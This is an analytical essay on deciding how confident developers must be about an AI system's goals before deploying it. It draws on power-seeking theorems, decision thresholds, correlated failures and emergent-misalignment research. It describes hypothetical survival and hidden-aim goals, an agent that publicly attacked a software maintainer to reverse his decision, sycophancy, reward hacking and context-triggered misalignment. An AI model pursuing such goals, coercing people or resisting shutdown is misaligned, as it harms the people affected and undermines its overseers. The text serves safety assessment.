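By analogy, the developer in the example might learn nothing about the completion goal from ten thousand more chats, but a good deal from a few trials in a sandbox with dummy credentials. The two kinds of test would also complement each other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two data sources resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. A chat test that picks out approval and an agent test that picks out completion, survival and the hidden aim would together give the developer the three groups it needs.

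All these results assume a demonstrator that pursues one fixed reward in every environment, in the same roughly rational way. A language model may have no such reward, and one that recognised a sandbox might behave differently there. The theorems are still useful because they assume the easiest case one could reasonably expect, and even then, observing an honest system with a single goal only in chat could leave that goal undetermined.

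### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the example, completion, survival and the hidden aim are quite different goals, but all three make the agent too dangerous to deploy. One possible reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that many goals would give a system similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because these help achieve almost any goal. If that is right, the developer has to rule out many goals but does not have to tell most of them apart.

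Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and shutdown is a state that it can never leave. They define the power that a state s gives the agent as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards if its reward function were R, and E averages over a range of possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite.

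Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The main theorems concern what most reward functions favour, where "most" means most of the versions produced by taking any reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward. For example, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward might settle in one of three states (shutdown, room A or room B), with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 assigned in some order. Shutdown gets the top reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent does best to avoid it in the other four. With 99 rooms and all rewards different, avoiding shutdown is best in 99% of the shufflings.

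Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with suitable symmetries, at least half of the ways to shuffle any reward function's values among states favour the action that keeps more options open. The symmetry conditions are hard to meet for agents that discount the future, but easier for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time. For the second group, the result covers many environments in which the agent can be shut down. This connects power-seeking to time, since an agent that cares only about its next reward gains nothing by keeping options for later.

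The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

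Turner and Tadepalli later extended the approach to a wider range of decision-makers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, partly because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward. Turner, the first author of both papers, has since written on his website, TurnTrout, that the focus on optimal policies is "misleading as an alignment frame".

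The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that we can learn little about any actual agent from the share of shufflings, because an agent acts on the values it has and not on shufflings of them. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he also argued that developers do not pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward but may find it hard.

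Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most shufflings favour entering it. A defender could accept this, but then developers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, but then counting states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

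This seems right as an objection to treating the counts as probabilities, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the states. It is a weaker objection to the modest claim that a long-running agent with a task to finish may have a reason to stay switched on. Thorstad also doubts that capable language models would misunderstand human wishes so badly. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That is weak evidence about its goals, since a model whose only goal was approval would have refused too.

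His argument about degree is stronger. He notes that money would serve many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank to get it. An agent that slightly preferred to keep running might postpone its shutdown by a minute or copy itself to another server, and the theorems don't help predict which. They justify keeping the survival goal on the list of hypotheses for the database agent, but the loss of 15 and the probability that a trained model has such a goal would have to come from other sources.

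### How risk accumulates over a long task

A longer task can make a goal unacceptable even if the system's tools stay the same. Suppose a goal gives a system a 0.0001 chance of doing harm at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful step in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 0.5% over 50 steps and 63% over 10,000. If each harmful step causes a loss of 20 units and the system carries on afterwards, the expected loss is 0.1 units over 50 steps and 20 over 10,000. It reaches the agent's tolerance of 10 units at 5,000 steps.

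Two hundred chats of 50 steps each would give the same 63%, but the developer can intervene between chats, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An unattended agent might take all 10,000 steps before anyone checks on it, and that kind of delay undermines Christiano's low-stakes argument.

It is often wrong to assume that the risk of harm from a goal is independent at each step, because a goal usually persists, whereas typing errors may occur independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a bad goal, which would lead to harm at 1% of steps, and a 99% chance that it would do no harm. The chance of harm at any single step is again 0.0001. Over 50 steps the total is about 0.4%, close to the independent case. Over 10,000 steps it is about 1%, because the model will almost certainly do harm if it has the bad goal and will do none otherwise.

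A developer who had seen only short tasks would struggle to tell the two situations apart, although they call for different responses. If the harm comes from independent slips, almost every long run is dangerous, and the remedy is greater reliability or more frequent checks. If it comes from a goal, 99% of such models would be safe for any length of task, so it would be very useful to find out whether this model has the bad goal. The second situation is also worse for a developer who runs many copies, since every copy would have the same bad goal.

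Dependence can also raise the risk. An agent that sabotages each 10,000-step task exactly once, at a random moment, also has a 0.0001 chance of harm at each step, but it is certain to do harm by the end. In more ordinary cases, an early error makes later ones more likely. If the database agent mislabels a table on the first day, it may base all its later work on the wrong label. The risk can also jump midway if the agent finds a credential that opens other systems, and an agent with a hidden aim might behave perfectly until then. Frequent checks lower the risk by catching errors before the agent builds on them. The chance of harm measured over the first 50 steps may therefore be a poor guide to the chance at step 5,000, even if the goal and tools stay the same.

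### Why wider affordances usually exclude more goals

When a system gains affordances, the worst it could do stays the same or gets worse, and goals that were harmless only because the system had no opportunity to act on them can become dangerous. This is the main reason the loss from the hidden aim rises from 0.5 to 1,000 in the example.

The expected loss does not always rise with the worst-case loss, because it depends on which of the available actions a goal favours. A new affordance can even make a goal acceptable again. For example, a system determined to finish its task might use a colleague's password if it has no access of its own, and giving it a suitable account would remove its reason to do so. A way to ask a person for help could also make several imperfect goals less harmful, and an approval-seeking assistant might mislead people less if a search tool let both it and its users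 check the facts.

Real deployments also tend to change in several respects at once. When the model moves from chat to the database, it loses most of its audience, so the loss from the approval goal falls from 3 to 0.5. The tolerance also rises from 1 to 10, perhaps because the work is worth more to the company, and this would have made the approval goal acceptable even at its old loss. The credentials play no part in making it acceptable. If the developer instead gave them to the public chat assistant, the model would keep its whole audience. With a tolerance of 1 for harm done in conversation and 10 for harm done through the database, only the intended goal would then remain acceptable.

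## How loss asymmetry and irreversibility set the required confidence

A developer who knows which goals would be unacceptable in a deployment still has to decide how improbable those goals must be. That depends on how much the developer would gain if the system's goal is acceptable and how much they would lose if it isn't.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the system's goal is unacceptable. Let B be the benefit of deploying the system if its goal is acceptable, and L the expected loss if it is not. Both compare deploying with not deploying, which counts as zero. Deploying has a positive expected value if

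(1 − p)B − pL > 0,

which rearranges to

p < B/(B + L).

Suppose, again with invented numbers as in the five-goal example, that a chat assistant would bring a benefit of 1 if its goal is acceptable and a loss of 4 if it isn't. The developer should deploy it only if p is below 1/5, or 20%. For an agent with a benefit of 10 and a loss of 10,000, the threshold is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. The agent's benefit is ten times as large as the assistant's, but its potential loss is 2,500 times as large, so the developer has to be about 99.9% sure that its goal is acceptable, instead of 80% sure.

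Doctors have a version of the same rule. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing "has the disease" with "has an acceptable goal" and H with L gives the rule for deployment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before they start chemotherapy.

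According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the formula widely, partly because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. One possible reason for this gap is double counting, where the same outcome helps define both the disease and the harm.

A developer could make a similar mistake by counting the same probability twice. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that an agent has an unacceptable goal, and an agent with such a goal has a one-in-ten chance of destroying records worth 100,000. The expected loss L if the agent has such a goal is then 10,000, and the threshold is still 0.1%. The developer should compare the threshold with 0.5%, and so should not deploy the agent. The chance that the records will be destroyed is only 0.05%, but comparing the threshold with that figure would be a mistake because L already includes the one-in-ten chance.

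### Waiting to learn more

The rule compares deploying now with never deploying, but the developer can often wait and learn more about the system. Economists published two papers on this kind of decision in 1974. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefits, in which case an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity. Planners who wait can learn more about what a forest is worth while they can still choose whether to fell it.

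The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. Suppose the agent would be worth 1 in each of ten periods. If its goal is bad, it causes an irreversible loss of 10,000 as soon as the developer deploys it. The developer can deploy it now, or wait one period and learn whether its goal is bad.

Deploying now is worth 10(1 − p) − 10,000p, which is positive if p is below about 0.1%. Waiting is worth 9(1 − p), because the developer gives up one period but never deploys a bad agent. Deploying now is better than waiting only if

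10(1 − p) − 10,000p > 9(1 − p),

which means that p must be below 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The option to wait makes the required probability ten times smaller.

| Probability of a bad goal | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting one period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.05% | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5% | −40 | 9.0 |

In the middle row, a developer who checked only that deployment had a positive expected value would deploy and lose 4 units compared with waiting. Traeger (2014) explains how two measures of the value of waiting are related. Quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning for someone who has already held off. It is 5 in this row, because learning the truth removes a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 10,000. The option value used in investment theory is the net value of waiting. It is about 4 here, because the developer also gives up a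 period worth about 1.

A developer often has more choice than this, such as how many customers to give the agent to. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the original results covered all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. Later economists argued that the irreversibility effect often fails when people can choose an amount and benefits are nonlinear. Narain and colleagues think it still holds widely and that true exceptions are unusual. They define the effect as existing when the prospect of better information leads people to make a first choice at least as flexible as it would otherwise have been. The effect does not mean that waiting is always best, as the top row shows.

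### What waiting can teach

The example assumes the developer will certainly learn the truth. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.

Suppose instead that the developer spends the waiting period on a test that catches half of all agents with bad goals and never rejects one with good goals. The other half of the bad agents would be deployed, so waiting is worth 9(1 − p) − 5,000p. Deploying at once is better than waiting if p is below about 0.02%. If p is above about 0.18%, even an agent that passed would be too risky to deploy, so there is no reason to run the test. Between these figures, the developer should test the agent and deploy it if it passes.

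Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar pair of thresholds for doctors, who should withhold treatment without testing if the disease is unlikely enough and treat without testing if it is likely enough. A mediocre test is therefore most useful to a developer who is already fairly sure of an agent's goal, although it is hard to show that any test is good enough when the developer's chance of being wrong is already so low.

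Sometimes the developer can learn more by using the system than by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, from learning by waiting, which delays any gains. A limited pilot is a compromise between the two. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a way to get information without committing fully.

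Suppose the developer first runs a pilot that gives the agent a hundredth of the records for one period. If the agent's goal is good, the pilot earns 0.01 and the developer can deploy the agent fully for the other nine periods. If its goal is bad, the pilot loses 100 and reveals the problem. The pilot has a positive expected value if p is below 9.01/109.01, or about 8%, compared with 0.1% for full deployment from the start.

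That is a large improvement, but it depends on the bad goal being detectable during the pilot, and a hidden goal might not be. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* also cites earlier work on when a series of decisions preserves an option. The possible loss must be bounded, and the decision-maker must have a meaningful choice later. A pilot fails the first condition if the agent can use its credentials to reach the rest of the records. It may fail the second if the company has already promised the full service to its customers.

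What a developer learns about safety can also become outdated as capabilities grow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development to learn about safety. In its model, knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−dΔF) of its value after a capability gain of ΔF, where d measures how poorly the knowledge transfers, so about half the value remains when dΔF is 0.7. Learning first is best in the paper's main scenario, where knowledge transfers fully and research is equally productive throughout. Learning later may be better if more capable models would make the research more productive, but the developer would then face the earlier dangers without that knowledge.

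### How quickly someone notices

Whether a loss is irreversible is less clear than the examples suggest. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls the idea poorly defined because time runs in one direction, so any loss is irreversible in a sense. A developer can more practically ask how much harm the system would do before somebody stopped it.

Suppose an agent with a good goal is worth 10 in total, while one with a bad goal causes a loss of 10 per period until the developer notices and withdraws it. If the developer notices after one period, deployment has positive expected value only when the probability of a bad goal is below 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. If noticing takes k periods, the total loss is 10k and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + k), which is 25% for three periods and 10% for nine.

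Halving the time to detection through monitoring therefore lowers the required confidence exactly as much as halving the damage per period, as in Christiano's limit for low-stakes situations. Monitoring would not help with the loss of 10,000, because the agent causes all of it at once.

Even when the loss is only 10, a developer who could learn the truth by waiting one period should wait if p is above 1/11 (about 9%). But waiting may reveal nothing if the problem appears only in real use, in which case the 50% threshold applies. A developer whose chat assistant might turn out to flatter people, as GPT-4o did, is roughly in the latter position, although some of the assistant's advice may do lasting harm before the developer withdraws it.

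### When copies fail together

Companies usually run many copies of a model. If 1,000 copies of the agent work for 1,000 companies and the losses simply add up, both B and L are 1,000 times as large, so the threshold stays at 0.1%.

The expected loss is the same whether or not the copies fail together. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, one will fail on average. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that all the copies share a bad goal, usually none will fail and very occasionally all 1,000 will, which also averages one.

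Simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same number of separate ones. If one company loses its records, it can hire specialists to recover them, but there may not be enough specialists for 1,000 companies at once. If 1,000 simultaneous failures did ten times as much harm as 1,000 separate ones, the threshold would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. When failures happen separately, the developer can also notice the first and fix the other copies, whereas copies with the same goal might all act on it before anyone notices.

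Shared faults also make it less useful to have agents check each other. Suppose two agents review each action, and each misses 1% of harmful ones. Together they will miss only 0.01% if their mistakes are independent, but 1% if they miss the same ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail on the same inputs, and that their agreement can make a wrong answer look reliable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that a few similar models will power many agents if current trends continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it.

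Using models from different companies may not help much. Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent replication in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used five coding agents and 23 models to produce 48 versions of the program, and many again failed together.

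According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found in simulated financial markets that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. It does not establish whether the pattern holds outside these simulations.

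All of this is evidence about shared errors, and two companies' models could have the same blind spots but different goals. Copies of a single model are more worrying because they would probably share any bad goal, even one that affects behaviour only in certain conditions.

### When nobody can estimate the losses

A developer might object that the 0.1% threshold is a guess because it depends on the figure of 10,000, which is itself a guess. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for setting limits on acceptable risk, but it calls the lack of reliable risk estimates their main limitation. Such estimates are hard to make because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers.

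A rough estimate of L is often enough, though. If B is 10 and L could be anything from 1,000 to 100,000, the threshold lies between about 0.01% and 1%. A developer who thinks there is a 5% chance of an unacceptable goal should not deploy the system, whatever L is within that range. They need a better estimate of L only if p falls between 0.01% and 1%.

A developer who deploys an agent without estimating L still in effect makes an assumption about it. If the agent is worth 10 when its goal is acceptable, and there is a 1% chance that its goal is unacceptable, deploying it makes sense only if L is below 990. Writing that assumption down would at least let other people challenge it.

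Errors in p matter too, and a company that wants to release a model can skew either number in its favor. Fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder for the company to decide later that a risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges that it also gives companies more reason to produce low estimates. The paper suggests using external assessors, and also splitting a risk into several events and asking different people to estimate each one.

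It also recommends that thresholds inform decisions without determining them until the estimates are more reliable. If a risk exceeded the threshold, for example, the company might have to notify its board or run more evaluations. This seems sensible for the agent's 0.1%, although a company that can overrule its own threshold may do so when the threshold matters most.

### Losses large enough to forbid every deployment

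As the possible loss L grows relative to the benefit B, the highest acceptable probability of an unacceptable goal, B/(B + L), approaches zero. If an agent with a benefit of 10 could cause a loss of a trillion, that probability would have to be below about 1 in 100 billion, which no assessment could plausibly show. It might seem that anyone could use this rule to block any release, even of an assistant that writes birthday messages, by imagining a bad enough catastrophe.

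L is an expected loss, however, so it reflects the probability that a system with a bad goal would cause the catastrophe. If a birthday assistant with a bad goal had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a loss of a trillion, that would add only 1 to L. An agent with administrator credentials at a power company might have a much more plausible way to cause enormous harm. A prohibitive threshold may then be correct, and the developer should look for a safer way to use the agent.

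An activity can sometimes proceed under a very low risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft still fly under this threshold, but engineers can test the parts and learn from decades of flights. Nobody has similar evidence about the goals of AI systems.

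Some industries set two limits on risk. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In such schemes, operators whose risk falls between the two limits must usually keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The objection is still partly right. The one-in-a-trillion figure for the birthday assistant is as much a guess as the size of the catastrophe, and a developer who guessed one in a billion would get a very different threshold. The rule gives little guidance when a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates the calculation.

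Not deploying a system can also lead to large losses. Anthropic's guidance on how its Claude models should behave tells them that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe, and the point applies to release decisions too. B should therefore include any harm that the system would prevent. If the agent would also prevent failures with losses of 90, B rises from 10 to 100 and the threshold from about 0.1% to about 1%. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to publish a system's weights, subtracts a penalty for each year of delay, as well as the harm that occurs before release.

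Developers must be careful about what they assume would happen if they did not deploy. A company might argue that releasing its system adds little risk because a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### When other people bear the losses

A developer can follow the rule correctly and still take far too much risk, because many of the losses fall on other people. Suppose an agent with an unacceptable goal would cost society 10,000 but the developer only 100, while the developer receives the whole benefit of 10. The developer's threshold is 10/110, or about 9%, while society's is 0.1%. If p is 5%, deployment has an expected gain of 4.5 for the developer and an expected loss of about 490 for society.

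Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh the harms of treatment by their own values, which is reasonable when the patients are the people at risk. A developer who weighs losses by their effect on the company is choosing for others. The developer may not receive all of the benefits either. If it received 1% of the benefits and bore 1% of the losses, its threshold would be the same as society's. If its share of the losses were larger than its share of the benefits, it would be too cautious.

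A regulator could correct this by basing the threshold on harm to society, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends. If the regulator is unsure how much the company cares about harm to others and what the company will learn, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". This caps how far the company can scale up a technology in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as new information arrives. They prove that, in their model, no other policy gives society a better worst-case outcome.

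The company in the model is keener on the technology than society is. If it stays below the cap, it is probably because scaling up is irreversible and more information might arrive, and in that case slowing down is good for society too. For AI agents, the cap might apply to the number of copies or the accounts they can reach. The proof assumes that the regulator wants what society wants and can enforce the cap. Enforcement would be difficult if customers could give agents new credentials without telling anyone.

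## The case for one strict assessment, and whether goals stay the same across deployments

If customers can connect a model to new tools without telling anyone, its developer cannot know which deployment to assess it for. Advocates of a single strict assessment conclude that the developer should assess the model once, before release, by the standard required for its most demanding possible use.

Every deployment of a model runs the same weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer can move the model from chat to a database job without retraining it, so a goal that would be dangerous in the database job may already be present in the chat assistant, where it can do little harm.

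The developer also cannot list the deployments in advance. A company that sells access through an API, which lets customers' software call the model, can watch for dangerous uses and cut customers off, but usually only after the use has begun. A company that has published the weights may never learn of such uses. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenClaw, a program that gives a model broad permissions and tools for personal use. When a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The company that trained the underlying model would have struggled to rate the stakes of that deployment beforehand, because someone else set it up.

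A strict assessment is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once. Even if it cost fifty times as much as a rough one, it would be cheaper than a separate rough assessment for each use if the model had more than fifty uses. The developer also wouldn't have to rate the stakes of each use, which is the step most open to error and bias when matching assessments to stakes.

A single strict assessment can fail a model for reasons that do not matter to most of its users. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a goal that would be unacceptable both in chat and as an agent. The thresholds calculated earlier were 20% for the chat assistant and 0.1% for the agent. A developer who applied the stricter threshold to both would withhold a chat assistant with an expected value of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

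### Reporting probabilities instead of a verdict

Philosophers of science argued about a similar problem in the 1950s. Richard Rudner claimed in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must make ethical judgements as part of their work. Evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

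Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that accepting a hypothesis would involve such a judgement, but denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus and that a batch of roller-skate bearings has no faults. We might use the bearings but throw away the vaccine, because an error would matter more with the vaccine. So far this agrees with Rudner. But the vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which. Any single verdict on the batch would therefore be too lenient for the children or too strict for the monkeys.

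Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both of them the same probability and let each decide. For AI systems, an assessor could investigate a model's goals once and publish the probabilities, and each deployer could then apply its own threshold. Given a 1% chance of an unacceptable goal, the chat developer would deploy the model and the agent's developer would not.

This approach keeps a single assessment but allows the verdict to differ between uses. Jeffrey explicitly rejected basing the verdict on the most demanding use, because even if someone could identify that use, the verdict would be wrong for every less demanding one. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but didn't explain when. Publishing a model's weights may be one such case, because the developer can no longer keep the model from its most dangerous users, so their use should be included in the calculation.

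Jeffrey also admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is on given evidence. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. The objection is somewhat persuasive for AI models, since researchers have no agreed way to calculate the probability of a hidden aim from a set of test results.

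Later philosophers have tried to defend Rudner's conclusion. Steele does so in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, partly by considering the form in which scientists must report their results to policy makers. The form of the report also matters in goal assessment, because the assessor must decide which hypotheses to assign probabilities to.

Suppose that, for the five goals in the earlier example, the assessor puts the probability of the approval goal at 25% and the combined probability of completion, survival and the hidden aim at 0.05%. With thresholds of 20% for the chat assistant and 0.1% for the agent, the model could be deployed only as an agent. If the assessor considered only the agent and reported a 99.95% chance that the goal is either the intended one or approval, the chat developer could not recover the 25% from that figure. If the assessor instead reported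 a 25.05% chance of some unintended goal, neither developer would deploy the model, even though it would be acceptable as an agent.

The assessor needs to report on three groups of goals, but would know this only after considering what each goal would lead the system to do in each deployment. The stakes therefore affect the assessment before anyone applies a threshold. Reporting on more goals helps, but assessors can always draw finer distinctions, such as how far an agent would go to avoid shutdown, and someone has to decide whether each one is worth the extra tests.

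This weakens Jeffrey's proposal but does not refute it. One report on three groups could still serve thousands of deployers, and would probably cost much less than thousands of separate assessments. But it would not serve deployers whose stakes the assessor had not foreseen, which is awkward for Jeffrey because his argument starts from the premise that stakes are hard to foresee.

### How much a clean result in chat is worth elsewhere

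A single assessment also relies on evidence from one setting to judge behaviour in another. How well this works depends on whether the model's goal stays the same across deployments.

Let m be the probability that a model would pursue an unacceptable goal as an agent. Let c be the probability that such a goal, if the model has it, is also at work in chat, and d the probability that chat tests would then catch it. Assume that the tests never raise a false alarm and cannot catch a goal that is not at work in chat. If the model passes, the probability that it would pursue an unacceptable goal as an agent becomes

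m(1 − cd)/(1 − mcd).

Suppose m is 5% and the tests are good, with d at 90%. If goals nearly always carry over, so that c is also 90%, a pass lowers the probability from 5% to about 1%. If c is 10%, the same pass lowers it only to about 4.6%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the tests.

Even someone certain that models have one goal everywhere would need better tests for the agent than for chat. With c at 100%, the probability after a pass is still about 0.5%, five times the agent's threshold.

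### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

The best-known evidence that bad behaviour carries over comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on answers to programming requests. The answers contained insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the new training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

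*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study's misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions its researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The 6% rate is probably the better guide to how far the behaviour spread.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that models in the control experiments did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code written for users who had requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The original researchers suggested that a lesson gives the model a way to explain the insecure code without assuming that the programmer means harm. If so, something like a character or an intention spreads from the training task to other behavior, as the single-assessment view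 would predict.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points on one test. They also trained versions of 12 open models (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) on either secure or insecure code and compared them. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Stopping the training earlier often prevented the problem. In five of the seven runs with the effect, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming detectably misaligned.

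Other kinds of training have produced higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each trained narrowly in medicine, finance or sports, on 168 prompts from outside those fields. The medicine model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

These rates are too low to show that one bad goal controls everything the models do, since even a model that answers badly a quarter of the time usually answers acceptably. A model with a secret long-term aim would also have little reason to praise Nazis to a tester. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The models' internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would get bad answers, so the unevenness is not just noise.

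The kind of misbehaviour varies too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommended harmful things. It adds that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such wide effects.

Emergent misalignment also creates a problem for the case for one strict assessment, which it seems to support. Customers often fine-tune models, which changes the weights the developer assessed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more, although they caution that such models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. If the pattern holds, a model that did very well in its one strict assessment could be among the easiest for a customer to misalign by accident.

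### Misbehaviour that survives in one context

Developers who discover broad misalignment will try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues tested how much misalignment remains after several common remedies, and their results are the strongest evidence against judging a system's behavior in one setting from its behavior in another.

The researchers first mixed the insecure code with ordinary examples of helpful, harmless chat. GPT-4o models trained on these mixtures gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure training data. The rate rose to 25% for the model trained on 90% insecure code and to 22.3% for the one trained on only 20%.

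Next they trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. This nearly eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, and nearly all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The remedy worked quite well, but a model that handled a million requests of this kind would still give about 4,100 misaligned answers.

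MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Their models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real training tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Chat-style safety training then improved their behaviour in chat, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who cleared a model as a chat assistant and then deployed it as an agent could miss this kind of misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the first part of the result, the spread from reward hacking to wider misalignment, in a simple open-source environment.

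Both studies also support a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable there, so that it doesn't have to learn to be the sort of assistant that misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues found that this too can leave a trigger. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that told it to. When the same prompt appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself.

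Some triggers would be very hard to guess. The researchers trained models on recipes, and the only ones with poisonous ingredients were for fish. A GPT-4o model with 20% poisonous recipes in its training data gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A safety assessor has more reason to worry about the coding prompt than the fishing trip. Agents often write code or fill in templates, so some of the cues that revealed the misalignment are also ordinary differences between an agent and a chat assistant.

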